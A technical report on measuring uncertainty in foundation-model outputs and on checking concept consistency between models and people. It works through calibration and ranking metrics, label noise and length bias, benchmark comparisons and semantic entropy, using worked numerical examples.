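# Measuring uncertainty in foundation-model outputs and checking that models share concepts with each other and with people

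## What uncertainty estimates and concept checks are for

Foundation models are large neural networks that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many jobs, such as answering questions, describing photographs or writing code. Their output is often right, but wrong output reads much the same. Researchers look for wrong answers in two ways. Uncertainty quantification gives an output an uncertainty score that should be higher when the output is more likely to be wrong. Concept checking tests whether a model applies a category such as "wheel" or "gun" to the same things as another model does, or as the people who rely on it do.

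*Semantic Verification of Foundation Models*, a talk by Susmit Jha of the research institute SRI International, gives an example in which both problems occur at once (programme of HCSS, a conference on high-confidence software, 12 May 2025). One model gives only a 30% chance that the instrument a person is holding is a gun. Another describes a person in military gear who is ready to take a "shot", meaning a photograph. A system that merges these outputs drops the 30% estimate, interprets "shot" as gunfire, and reports a threat.

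Jha labels the faults "Missing Uncertainty Quantification" and "Concept Conflation", and they are different problems. The 30% estimate was left out of the final report, so readers couldn't tell that the odds were better than two to one against a gun. The description using "shot" was correct, but the merging system filed it under the wrong category, an error unrelated to uncertainty.

Keeping the 30% estimate would not have stopped the system from misreading "shot". Suppose it starts from 30%, takes "shot" to mean gunfire, and treats that message as ten times likelier if there is a gun than if there isn't. The odds rise from 3:7 to 30:7, and the probability of a gun rises to 81%. The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on the wrong meaning of "shot". If the system had instead read the word correctly but still lost the 30% estimate, it would report that someone about to take a photograph is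 certainly holding a gun.

Jha's example comes from a design in which a committee of models use one another's inferences as part of their input. In *Towards Scalable, Trustworthy, and Collaborative AI*, slides for SRI's summer school, Jha asks that each layer of such a system produce "not a decision but a distribution over decisions". The HCSS talk goes further, describing quantified uncertainty and consistent concepts as "essential" and calling on developers to verify that the concepts in foundation models are "aligned mutually and with humans".

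Jha makes this claim in the talk but does not test it. The reported results are for a fine-tuning method that improves uncertainty estimates and, separately, for a comparison of how an image classifier and a larger model represent trucks. A test of the claim would run one system with both checks, with each alone and with neither, and count the errors that get through. After describing the methods, this report considers whether other evidence supports the claim.

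### Tokens, sampling and embeddings

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) classifies foundation models by their inputs and outputs. Large language models take in text and produce text. Multimodal language models also accept images, sound or video and reply in text, while other foundation models generate images or video.

A language model builds its answer one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the basic training task as predicting the next one. Given a question, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding procedure picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, write the probability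 of a whole answer y to a question x as the product of these steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each give about 0.36, so a low probability for a long answer may reflect little more than its length.

Variation between runs comes from the step that picks each token, which can also hide the model's uncertainty. If a model is completing "The person is holding a", it might give "camera" a probability of 0.5, "gun" 0.3 and "phone" 0.2. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it outputs "camera" every time, and the text doesn't show that "gun" had a probability of 0.3. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so ten runs would produce "gun" about three times. A setting called temperature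 controls how often sampling picks something other than the most likely token. Because each token becomes part of the input for the next one, a different pick early on can change the rest of the answer.

A model can give different answers to the same question, so a simple way to measure its uncertainty is to ask several times and see how much the answers vary. Researchers have to compare the answers' meanings rather than their wording because, as Liang and colleagues point out, "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer.

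The network represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers called the token's embedding. Later layers update this vector based on the surrounding text. The word "shot" therefore starts with the same vector whether it appears beside "photographer" or "rifle", and only the context distinguishes the two uses. If a system receives "ready to take a shot" next to "military gear", with no mention of a camera, little in the text indicates that "shot" refers to photography.

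Researchers also use "embedding" for a vector that represents a whole sentence or picture. If training has gone well, vectors for similar meanings are close together. Researchers often measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between the vectors. A vision-language model such as CLIP places images and text in the same space, so a program can compute whether a photograph is closer to "a person holding a camera" or to "a person holding a gun". Many concept checks use comparisons like this.

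### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty by its source into aleatoric and epistemic. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces "aleatoric" to the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and "epistemic" to the Greek word for knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give an example of each. Uncertainty about an upcoming coin flip is aleatoric, because even the best model can only give a probability for heads and more information will not help. Someone who knows no Swahili and has to guess whether "kichwa" means head or tail may be just as unsure, but their uncertainty is epistemic, because they could look the word up and learn that it means head.

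A popular formula separates the two. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is: an even choice between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. Take a collection of candidate models that all fit the data so far. Then

total uncertainty = average entropy of each model's prediction + disagreement between the models

where the disagreement term is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model. For the coin, every candidate gives 50/50. The average entropy is 1 bit, the disagreement is 0, and all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. For "kichwa", let half the candidates give "head" with certainty and half give "tail". Each has an entropy of 0, yet the mixture has an entropy of 1 bit, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic.

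The source of the uncertainty matters when an agent can decline to decide, wait or look for more information. Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge that it may be irrelevant when the agent must decide at once. In Jha's example, if the 30% came from a blurred frame, a second frame might bring it close to 0% or 100%.

The best action also depends on how bad each mistake would be. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) proposes measuring uncertainty as the loss one should expect from the best available action, given one's beliefs. Suppose a missed gun carries a loss of 10 and a false alarm a loss of 1. At a 30% chance of a gun, raising the alarm is better because its expected loss is 0.7, compared with 3 for staying silent. If both mistakes carry a loss of 1, silence is better, at 0.3 compared with 0.7. A 30% chance is therefore not enough reason by itself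 to ignore the person. It can justify asking for identification but not opening fire, and a guard needs the estimate for either decision. The estimate must also be calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the things given a 30% chance of being guns turn out to be guns.

Researchers define "aleatoric" and "epistemic" in substantively different ways. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, count seven schools of thought and find that popular definitions "directly contradict each other". Their central case has the same form as the "kichwa" calculation. A learner has ruled out all but two models, one of which always predicts yes and the other always no. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between the models call it maximal here, while those who define it by the number of models that remain possible call it nearly zero.

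Bickford Smith and colleagues similarly object that researchers use each name for several distinct mathematical quantities. They add that the quantities in the popular formula can be poor estimates of what people take them to measure. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review of the field for physics, also warns that the terms "are not always consistently used".

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can also be hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments, including some on image classifiers, in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, meaning that they put the inputs in almost the same order.

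Some of the disagreement may be unavoidable, because whether uncertainty is aleatoric (irreducible) or epistemic (reducible) depends on the set-up. A coin toss is no longer pure chance for an observer who knows the coin's exact physical state. Kirchhof and colleagues make the same point about chatbots with the question of when the first Harry Potter film came out. The answer depends on the country, so the uncertainty is aleatoric if the chatbot must answer the question as it stands, but epistemic if it can first ask "In which country?"

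Papers on language models often use working definitions of uncertainty that suit what they can measure. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) treats aleatoric uncertainty as the variation in one model's own answers and epistemic uncertainty as doubt about the choice of model. These definitions can reverse the textbook labels. For example, a language model with poor Swahili might answer "head" in half its samples and "tail" in the other half. Hüllermeier and Waegeman would call that ignorance epistemic, but Hamidieh and colleagues would count the variation as aleatoric. If the model instead gives the wrong answer, "tail", every time, the variation is zero, so measures of a single model's variation cannot detect this confident error.

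The language-model usage is more practical here because it refers to things an outsider can measure from text alone. But it also means readers have to check how each "aleatoric" score was computed.

### Concepts, and who has to share them

In these checks, a concept is a rule or category that sorts cases into those that fall under it and those that do not. "Wheel" sorts parts of objects, and "sunk cost" sorts ways of reasoning about money already spent. A concept is different from the word for it, since a single word such as "shot" can name at least two concepts. In *Delineation, Probing and Tracking of Concepts in LLMs*, Abdelwahab and colleagues (2026) apply this definition by delineating a concept with a dataset in which it is present and then absent. They use such data to develop a probe, a small detector for the concept in a language model's embeddings.

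Concepts are also related to one another. Uceda Sosa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Conceptual Diagnostics for Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models*, give the example that a rule for all surgeons must hold for cardiac surgeons. A model that accepts the general rule but rejects the particular one has made a mistake, even if nobody can tell which answer is wrong. Because concepts are related, one right answer is also weak evidence that a model understands a concept. Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency*, ask whether a language model that answers "yes" to "Are mountains tall?" knows what a mountain is, and propose using its answers to related questions to find out.

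The practical reason for checking concepts is that engineers write requirements in words, such as "brake for pedestrians", while a neural network computes on numbers that carry no such labels. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) calls this a "semantic gap" and counts it among the barriers to verifying aircraft and autonomous vehicles that contain neural networks. A requirement about pedestrians is of little use unless the network's corresponding category covers the same people.

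Jha's phrase "aligned mutually and with humans" combines two separate requirements. Cross-model concept consistency is agreement between two models in how they represent or apply a concept. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, check it for an image classifier, a network that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. They build a map from the classifier's internal representations to those of CLIP, then test statements in terms that people understand. Jha's summer-school slides give examples of such statements: a car is likely metallic, and something with a tail is unlikely to be a car.

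Human concept alignment is agreement between how a model uses a concept and how the relevant people use it. A check has to specify whose usage counts, because a press photographer and a firearms instructor understand "shot" differently. Mangal and colleagues choose human-readable concepts, and CLIP learned from captioned images, so it plausibly picked up something of how people use the words. But a classifier that matches CLIP may still not match people. If CLIP represents "metallic" incorrectly, the classifier can pass the test by making the same error.

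Agreement between models is only loosely related to their agreement with people. Suppose two models each sort cases into "threat" and "not a threat", and each matches people's judgement on 90% of them. The models agree with each other on every case if they make the same errors, but disagree on 20% if their errors fall on different cases. Two models can therefore agree perfectly and both be wrong on one case in ten, for instance because both count anyone in military gear as a threat.

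The first step is to decide what counts as a correct answer. The next is to estimate uncertainty from repeated answers, the model's own confidence and other models, and to set a threshold for acting on the result. Concept checks then compare models' concepts with each other and with people's. The last step is to determine whether these checks catch errors that uncertainty scores miss, and how a deployed system should use both.

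## Deciding what counts as correct and testing a score

An uncertainty score predicts whether an output is wrong, so a developer has to define "wrong" before testing the score. Suppose a chatbot summarises a patient's referral letter and adds that aspirin thins the blood. The statement is true, but the letter does not support it. One doctor might welcome the addition, while another might delete it. A score can be good at predicting factual errors but poor at predicting unsupported additions, so the developer needs separate labels for each.

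*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on four tasks, each with a different definition of an error. For RAGTruth, people marked every passage in a response that conflicts with the supplied text or goes beyond it. One marked passage makes the response an error, even if the passage is true. In PreciseWikiQA, a short answer is an error if it does not match a reference answer drawn from Wikipedia. LongWiki uses a second language model to split a long response into claims and check each one. The response is an error if a combined score for the accuracy and number of its claims is below 0.5. The questions in NonExistentRefusal are about things that do not exist, and the only correct response is to reject the premise.

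Liang and colleagues distinguish the target of a score (such as correctness), the criterion that decides whether an output meets the target, and the metric that measures how well the score tracks the outcome. They find that papers often don't state the criterion, and that researchers then compare results that rest on different notions of correctness.

### Labels from people, word overlap and judge models

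Human labels come closest to what users care about, but they are slow and expensive to collect, and people disagree. Some tasks have no single correct answer. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives summarisation as an example, and uses "correct" as shorthand for whatever label suits the application.

Most studies therefore label answers automatically. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of doing so. It checked them against human judgments of 450 answers that a small language model had given to short factual questions, with four people judging each answer.

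The older automatic methods count shared words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words shared by an answer and a reference, in the same order but with gaps allowed. Its F1 version combines the share of the answer's words that match (precision) with the share of the reference's words that match (recall). If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", precision is 1/6, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.29. Several studies count an answer as right only if F1 is at least 0.5, so they would mark this correct answer wrong. If the reference is the full sentence and the model writes "The capital of France is Lyon", F1 is 0.83 and the wrong answer passes.

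Using recall alone fixes the first problem, but then "Lyon, Marseille or Paris" gets a full score. Santilli and colleagues also tested methods that compare the embeddings of the answer and the reference. These also need a cut-off, and the best one varies by task.

A judge model is a language model that reads a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, then labels the model's answer right or wrong. In Santilli and colleagues' comparison, the labels closest to people's came from a large judge model and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether one text supports another. They recommend judge models, but advise checking them against human labels before using them on a new task.

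That check matters because judge models make errors too. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) collects questions on which judges disagree. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), a study of ranking language models, finds that judges' scores systematically favour stronger models. If the same model both judges answers and helps to compute the uncertainty score, its mistakes can affect both its judgments and the score, making the score look better than it is.

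Changing the judge sometimes makes little difference. When Agnimo and colleagues relabelled answers with a different judge, the labels on two short-answer tasks hardly changed. On long responses, the new judge found fewer errors but ranked the responses' quality in much the same order, so the comparison between uncertainty scores held. The choice of judge would still matter to a developer who needs the actual error rate on long responses, because the two judges gave different rates.

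### Four ways to measure a score

Each answer has a confidence c and a label y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If calibration is perfect, a fraction c of the answers with confidence c are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) estimates how far a model is from this. It sorts N answers into bins by confidence, with n answers in a given bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = sum over bins of (n / N) × |share right in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

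The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and label:

Brier = average of (c − y)²

It is 0 for a model that is certain and right every time, and 1 for one that is certain and wrong every time.

AUROC uses only the order of the scores. Draw one wrong answer and one right answer at random:

AUROC = P(the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty score) + ½ P(the two scores are equal)

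The risk-coverage curve describes what happens when a system answers only the questions on which it is most confident. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers:

risk at coverage k = wrong answers among the most confident share k ÷ all answers in that share

The area under this curve is lower for better scores.

Consider a model that is right 80% of the time and always says "80%". All its answers fall into one bin, where the confidence and the share right are both 0.8, so the ECE is 0 and the model is perfectly calibrated. But every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. A reviewer who uses this score to choose which answers to check might as well pick at random. Now take a model with the same accuracy that says "60%" whenever it is right and "50%" whenever it is wrong:

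| | Always says 80% | Says 60% when right, 50% when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.42 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Error rate when answering the most confident 80% | 20% | 0% |

The model whose confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones has the worse ECE and Brier score. A developer can easily fix this by using some labelled answers to learn that 60% means right and 50% means wrong. The same fix doesn't help the model that always gives 80%, because its right and wrong answers get the same number. The ECE also depends on the bins. If 50% and 60% fall into one bin, the ECE in the right-hand column drops from 0.42 to 0.22, although the model has not changed.

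Real scores can behave like the constant one. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, tested uncertainty scores for language models on tasks that included HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For the model Qwen3-4B, one score based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.50 and a Brier score of 0.25, the same values that a constant confidence of 50% would produce. Its ECE was 0.17. Asking the model whether its own answer was true gave a better AUROC (0.64) but a much worse ECE and a worse Brier score (both 0.40). A comparison based on calibration alone would have picked the token-probability score, even though it distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones no better than chance.

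The area under the risk-coverage curve has a different weakness in that it depends on how often the model is wrong. A random ranking has an area of 0.20 when 20% of answers are wrong and 0.60 when 60% are wrong. Even a perfect ranking has an area of about 0.02 at the 20% error rate. Many researchers therefore report the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which is the score's improvement over random rejection divided by the improvement a perfect ranking would achieve. The PRR is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and negative for one worse than random.

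### When length affects both the score and the label

Errors in the labels do less harm if they have nothing to do with the uncertainty score. Santilli and colleagues derive a formula for this case, which simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

where a is the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and b is the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. If both are 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 comes out as 0.74 and one of 0.70 comes out as 0.66. Both numbers are too low, but the better score still wins.

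Labelling errors that depend on the same thing as an uncertainty score can reverse the ranking of scores. Suppose half of a model's answers are long, and 80% are right whatever their length. A word-overlap method marks every long answer wrong and labels every short answer accurately. If the uncertainty score is just the answer's length, with longer answers counted as more uncertain, its true AUROC is 0.5 because length is unrelated to correctness. Its measured AUROC is 0.92, because five out of six answers labelled wrong are long and all those labelled right are short.

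Santilli and colleagues found a milder version of this in practice. They ran eight uncertainty methods with four language models on four question-answering datasets, changing only how they labelled the answers. Because answer probability shrinks with length, a score based on it treats long answers as more uncertain. ROUGE-L F1 also gives long answers lower marks. Counting tokens or characters was competitive with real uncertainty methods under the word-overlap and embedding labels, but came last under the judge labels.

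The ranking of the real methods also changed, and the authors suggest that length bias may explain why an earlier benchmark ranked answer probability so high. Their argument applies to anything that affects both the uncertainty score and the measure of correctness. Rare words, for instance, might make a model less certain and also reduce an answer's overlap with the reference.

Length can also be a warning sign. Agnimo and colleagues found that the share of RAGTruth responses with an unsupported passage rose from 27% among the shortest fifth to 85% among the longest fifth for the language model Llama-2-13B. People wrote these labels, and a long response has more places to go wrong. Counting tokens reached an AUROC of 0.75 on this task, higher than every uncertainty method they tested. Among responses of similar length, token count was close to chance, at 0.54 to 0.57. A benchmark should include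 length as a baseline and also compare scores within groups of similar length, because a method that only tracks length isn't worth the extra computation.

### Questions with several valid answers

Most benchmarks use questions with one right answer. On these, a model that knows the answer tends to repeat it, so variation suggests ignorance. But when asked to name a princess in *Frozen*, a well-informed model may say "Elsa" on one run and "Anna" on the next.

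Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, tested what such questions do to uncertainty scores for language models. They took 468 questions from one dataset and 2,553 from another, and estimated how probable each valid answer should be by counting how often Wikipedia pairs it with the subject of the question. For the princess they counted 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, which makes 67% and 33%. They then defined a model's epistemic uncertainty as the gap between this reference distribution p* and the model's own distribution p:

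gap = sum over answers of p*(answer) × log( p*(answer) / p(answer) )

On TriviaQA, where each question has one answer, the scores correctly ordered pairs of questions by this gap 65% to 91% of the time, depending on the method and the model. On the questions with several answers, the range was 49% to 67%, where guessing would give 50%. For the language model Gemma 3-12B, the accuracy of semantic entropy, which measures the variety of meanings among sampled answers, fell from 91% on TriviaQA to 55% and 66% on the two datasets with several answers per question. The accuracy of a score based on disagreement between three different models fell from at least 85% on TriviaQA to about 50% on the smaller of those two datasets.

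Part of the failure is unavoidable. Suppose a model gives "Elsa" and "Anna" a probability of 0.5 each. The gap is 0 if both answers are equally good, and log 2, or 0.69, if only "Elsa" is right. The model's distribution is the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only that distribution can distinguish the two cases. Tomov and colleagues prove a general version of this.

However, a model can have a large gap by their measure without giving a wrong answer. A model that says "Elsa" 99% of the time has a gap of 0.89 from the Wikipedia counts, which is larger than 0.69, yet every answer it gives is acceptable. The counts are also only a proxy for the right distribution, and a user who wants one princess has no reason to care about the ratio. The drop towards chance is strong evidence that the scores do not measure knowledge of the whole distribution, but weaker evidence that they miss bad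 answers.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, come closer to what a user would want. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions, checked by people. One question in each set has a single correct answer. A second, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," accepts any of several answers. The third leaves out information the model needs, so only a request for clarification counts as correct. They ran 16 uncertainty methods on five language models, including GPT-4.1, and measured PRR.

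Every method did best on the single-answer questions. Averaged over the models, semantic entropy had a PRR of 0.59 on these questions and 0.43 on questions with several valid answers. The PRR of semantic density, which scores an answer by how close other sampled answers are to it in meaning, fell from 0.64 to 0.39. Asking the model to state its confidence had the largest drop in PRR, from 0.61 to 0.26. Mixing underspecified questions with the single-answer ones also lowered the PRR of all 16 methods, to between 0.34 and 0.45.

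Open questions raise uncertainty scores, while underspecified questions lower them. If a question has ten equally good answers and the model knows them all, each gets a probability of about 0.1, so a good answer looks like a guess. When a question was underspecified, the models almost never asked what it meant. They picked one reading and answered consistently, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers. A single threshold would therefore flag many good answers to open questions and accept confident answers to underspecified ones.

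An earlier benchmark, *MAQA* (2024), also found that AUROC fell more on questions that call for several answers than on ambiguous questions from the AmbigQA dataset, most of which appear to have one answer.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combines an ambiguity signal with uncertainty scores, which predicts language models' errors better than the scores alone. The method needs training data labelled for ambiguity, and the paper tests it only on English text. Where such labels exist, it also makes sense to report results separately for ambiguous and unambiguous questions, because the overall average depends mostly on the proportion of each.

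### What the large comparisons find

Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 methods on their four tasks with three language models and found that no method ranked first everywhere, so a developer can't adopt a single method and skip most of this testing. The researchers measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of methods that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

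The average tau was only 0.09 to 0.13 when the model stayed fixed and the task changed, so a method that beat another on one task had about a 55% chance of beating it on a different task. Rankings carried over better, but unevenly, when the task stayed fixed and the model changed. Tau was then 0.71 on LongWiki, 0.66 on PreciseWikiQA, 0.34 on RAGTruth and 0.30 on NonExistentRefusal.

Some of the instability must come from the changing definition of an error. Accepting a false premise and straying from a source document are different failures, and there is little reason to expect one score to be best for detecting both. The models tested (Mistral-7B and two versions of Llama 2) are small and old because RAGTruth's human labels apply only to the specific responses those models wrote. The exact figures may not hold for current models, but the case for testing a score on the task at hand does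 not depend on them.

The worst-ranked methods varied less across tasks and models than the best-ranked ones. Two methods that measure how unusual a response's internal representation is were among the five worst in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. Among the best methods, the probability of the whole answer ordered responses much as two more elaborate methods did, with rank correlations of at least 0.78. It takes almost no computation, so it is a sensible first baseline for anyone with access to token probabilities.

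Ou and colleagues tested 21 methods on factual questions, school mathematics and programming, and found that two methods based on the similarity of sampled answers did best overall. But the results varied a great deal by task. When they asked Qwen3-1.7B whether its answer was true, the AUROC was 0.65 on factual questions, 0.37 on mathematics and 0.70 on programming.

The comparisons can conflict even over methods with the same name. Eccentricity measures how widely a model's sampled answers are scattered, and one version of it is among Agnimo and colleagues' seven best methods on average. In Ou and colleagues' tests on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.37 for Qwen3-1.7B, 0.34 for Qwen3-4B and 0.26 for Llama-3.2-1B, all well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Reversing the score would turn an AUROC of 0.26 into 0.74, so a difference in the teams' code is a more plausible explanation than a difference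 between the models. Anyone who adopts a published method should first check on a few labelled answers that its scores run in the expected direction.

AUROC and PRR also don't test the choice of threshold. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) tested 19 methods for language models and found that most were highly sensitive to the choice of threshold when the data used to set it differed from the data in use. Adversarial prompts did a lot of harm to the scores, while typos and earlier conversation did little.

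### How many labelled answers a test needs

The precision of an AUROC depends on the number of right answers and the number of wrong ones, and the wrong ones are usually scarce. A standard approximation by Hanley and McNeil gives the standard error for an AUROC of A with w wrong and r right answers:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (w − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (r − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (w × r)

Suppose a developer labels 200 answers, finds 160 right and 40 wrong, and measures an AUROC of 0.75. The standard error is 0.047, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 0.66 to 0.84. That is enough to show that the score beats guessing, but not to tell a mediocre score from a good one. The same calculation for other cases gives:

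| Labelled answers | Share right | Wrong answers | 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | 40 | 0.66 to 0.84 |
| 500 | 80% | 100 | 0.69 to 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 200 | 0.71 to 0.79 |
| 200 | 95% | 10 | 0.57 to 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 50 | 0.67 to 0.83 |

A few hundred labels are therefore usable for a model that is often wrong, but a model that is right 95% of the time needs a thousand or more. Sample size has the same effect in published results. For the two Qwen3 models, Ou and colleagues report error margins of less than one point on TriviaQA but mostly four to five points on HumanEval, which has only 164 problems. A three-point lead on HumanEval is therefore weak evidence that one uncertainty score is better than another.

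Measuring calibration also takes many labels, because every bin has to contain enough answers. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 50 answers at 80% confidence, the share that are right will typically differ from 80% by four or five percentage points by chance. ECE adds up the sizes of these differences, so they do not cancel out, and a small test makes a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated.

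These intervals account only for random variation in which answers were sampled, not for a judge model's mistakes. Having the judge label more answers does not reduce its error rate, so some of the budget should go to human checks of its labels.

To choose between two scores, a developer should test both on the same answers and compute an interval for the difference in performance. Agnimo and colleagues do this with a bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the labelled answers, allowing repeats, and recompute both AUROCs. They repeat both steps 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. If it includes zero, the data are not enough to tell which score is better.

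## Estimating uncertainty from repeated answers

The simplest uncertainty score uses the probability the model assigned to a single answer. Programs usually add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying them, and a lower total means more uncertainty. Long answers tend to have lower totals merely because they contain more tokens, so many researchers divide the total by the number of tokens, which is called length normalisation. The result is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For example, an answer with twenty tokens at probability 0.95 each and an answer with two tokens at 0.6 each both have a product of about 0.36, but their geometric means are 0.95 and 0.6.

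Averaging token probabilities can hide a model's uncertainty about the one token that matters. Suppose a model writes a twenty-token sentence that names a drug, giving the name a probability of 0.3 and every other token 0.99. The product is 0.25, which is low, but the geometric mean is 0.93. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that length normalisation amounts to assuming that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. In their tests, normalising made a large difference on a dataset with answers of mixed length and none on one where nearly all the answers were a few words long.

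Length normalisation also doesn't account for different wordings of the same answer. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over these three strings is 0.94 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms; 1 bit is 0.69 nats). A model that gives Paris, Rome and London those same probabilities has the same entropy, although it is far less sure which city is the capital.

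### Semantic entropy step by step

Kuhn and colleagues' solution is to group the answers by meaning before taking the entropy:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually ten.
2. Compare each new answer with the first member of every existing group. If each answer entails the other, meaning that a reader who knows the question could infer either one from the other, put the new answer in that group. Otherwise start a new group.
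3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the sums so that they total 1.
4. Take the entropy of the groups:

semantic entropy = − sum over groups of p(group) × ln p(group)

For the answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", grouping the first two gives them a combined probability of 0.9 and lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33. The entailment judgements in step 2 come from a second, usually smaller network trained to detect whether one sentence follows from another.

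Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a discrete version of semantic entropy for models whose token probabilities are hidden. In this version, each group's probability is the share of sampled answers in that group. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared the two versions and found that they assign almost the same probabilities to the groups.

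One of Farquhar and colleagues' test questions asks when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The correct answer is 1 October 1998. Suppose that out of ten sampled answers, six say "1 October 1998", three say "1998" and one says "1999". The discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90

The full date entails the year, but the year does not entail the full date, so the two-way rule keeps them apart. A user who only wants the year would count both as the same answer. That leaves groups of nine and one:

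−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.33

Both calculations use the same ten answers, but a system that rejects anything above 0.5 would reject the first case and accept the second. Farquhar and colleagues report a real error of this kind, in which their method grouped the full date separately from the year and flagged a correct answer as unreliable.

Merging too many answers is more dangerous. In another of their examples, a model sometimes says the cancer drug sotorasib targets KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. If the grouping model treated these as two spellings of one protein, the entropy would be zero.

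Semantic entropy therefore depends on judging whether answers express the same concepts. In Jha's example of the misread photographer, a model that grouped "about to take a shot" with "about to open fire" would count two very different messages as perfect agreement.

### How often the grouping goes wrong

Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand for each of two question-answering datasets. Their grouping model was right 92.7% of the time on one and about 95% on the other. Its accuracy fell to 61% on a sample of 100 judgements when they raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, because many of the answers were nonsense.

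McCabe and colleagues used harder questions, such as "Name a continent on Earth", which have several valid answers. They collected 100 answers from GPT-4o-mini to each of 131 questions, and one person sorted them by meaning. Two versions of entailment grouping matched that person's sorting on 80% to 89% of pairs of answers.

An error rate of 20% is enough to change the score. For some questions, the person put all the answers in one group, so the program could disagree only by wrongly separating answers. If it separates one of ten such answers from the rest, it gets 9 of the 45 pairs wrong, which is 20%. The entropy then rises from 0 to 0.33, the same as if one of the ten answers had really had a different meaning.

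The result can also depend on the order of the answers, because the program compares each new answer only with the first member of each group. An entailment model may match A with B and B with C but not A with C. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this but rarely saw it cause problems.

### Similarity instead of groups

A score can avoid yes-or-no grouping by using degrees of similarity. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives examples of accurate answers that fail the two-way test because they phrase the same process differently. It proposes averaging the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings over all pairs. As an uncertainty score for M answers, this becomes

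dispersion = 1 − [2 / (M(M − 1))] × sum over pairs of sim(answer i, answer j)

In the BSkyB example, if identical answers have a similarity of 1 and different ones have a similarity of 0, 18 of the 45 pairs match and the dispersion is 0.60. Raising the similarity between the full date and the year from 0 to 0.8 lowers the dispersion to 0.28, and treating them as identical lowers it to 0.20. A small error in a similarity therefore changes the dispersion only slightly, whereas a grouping error here changes it by 0.40.

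Similar answers can still contradict each other. For example, KRAS G12C and G12D differ by one letter and appear in much the same contexts, so their embeddings may be close.

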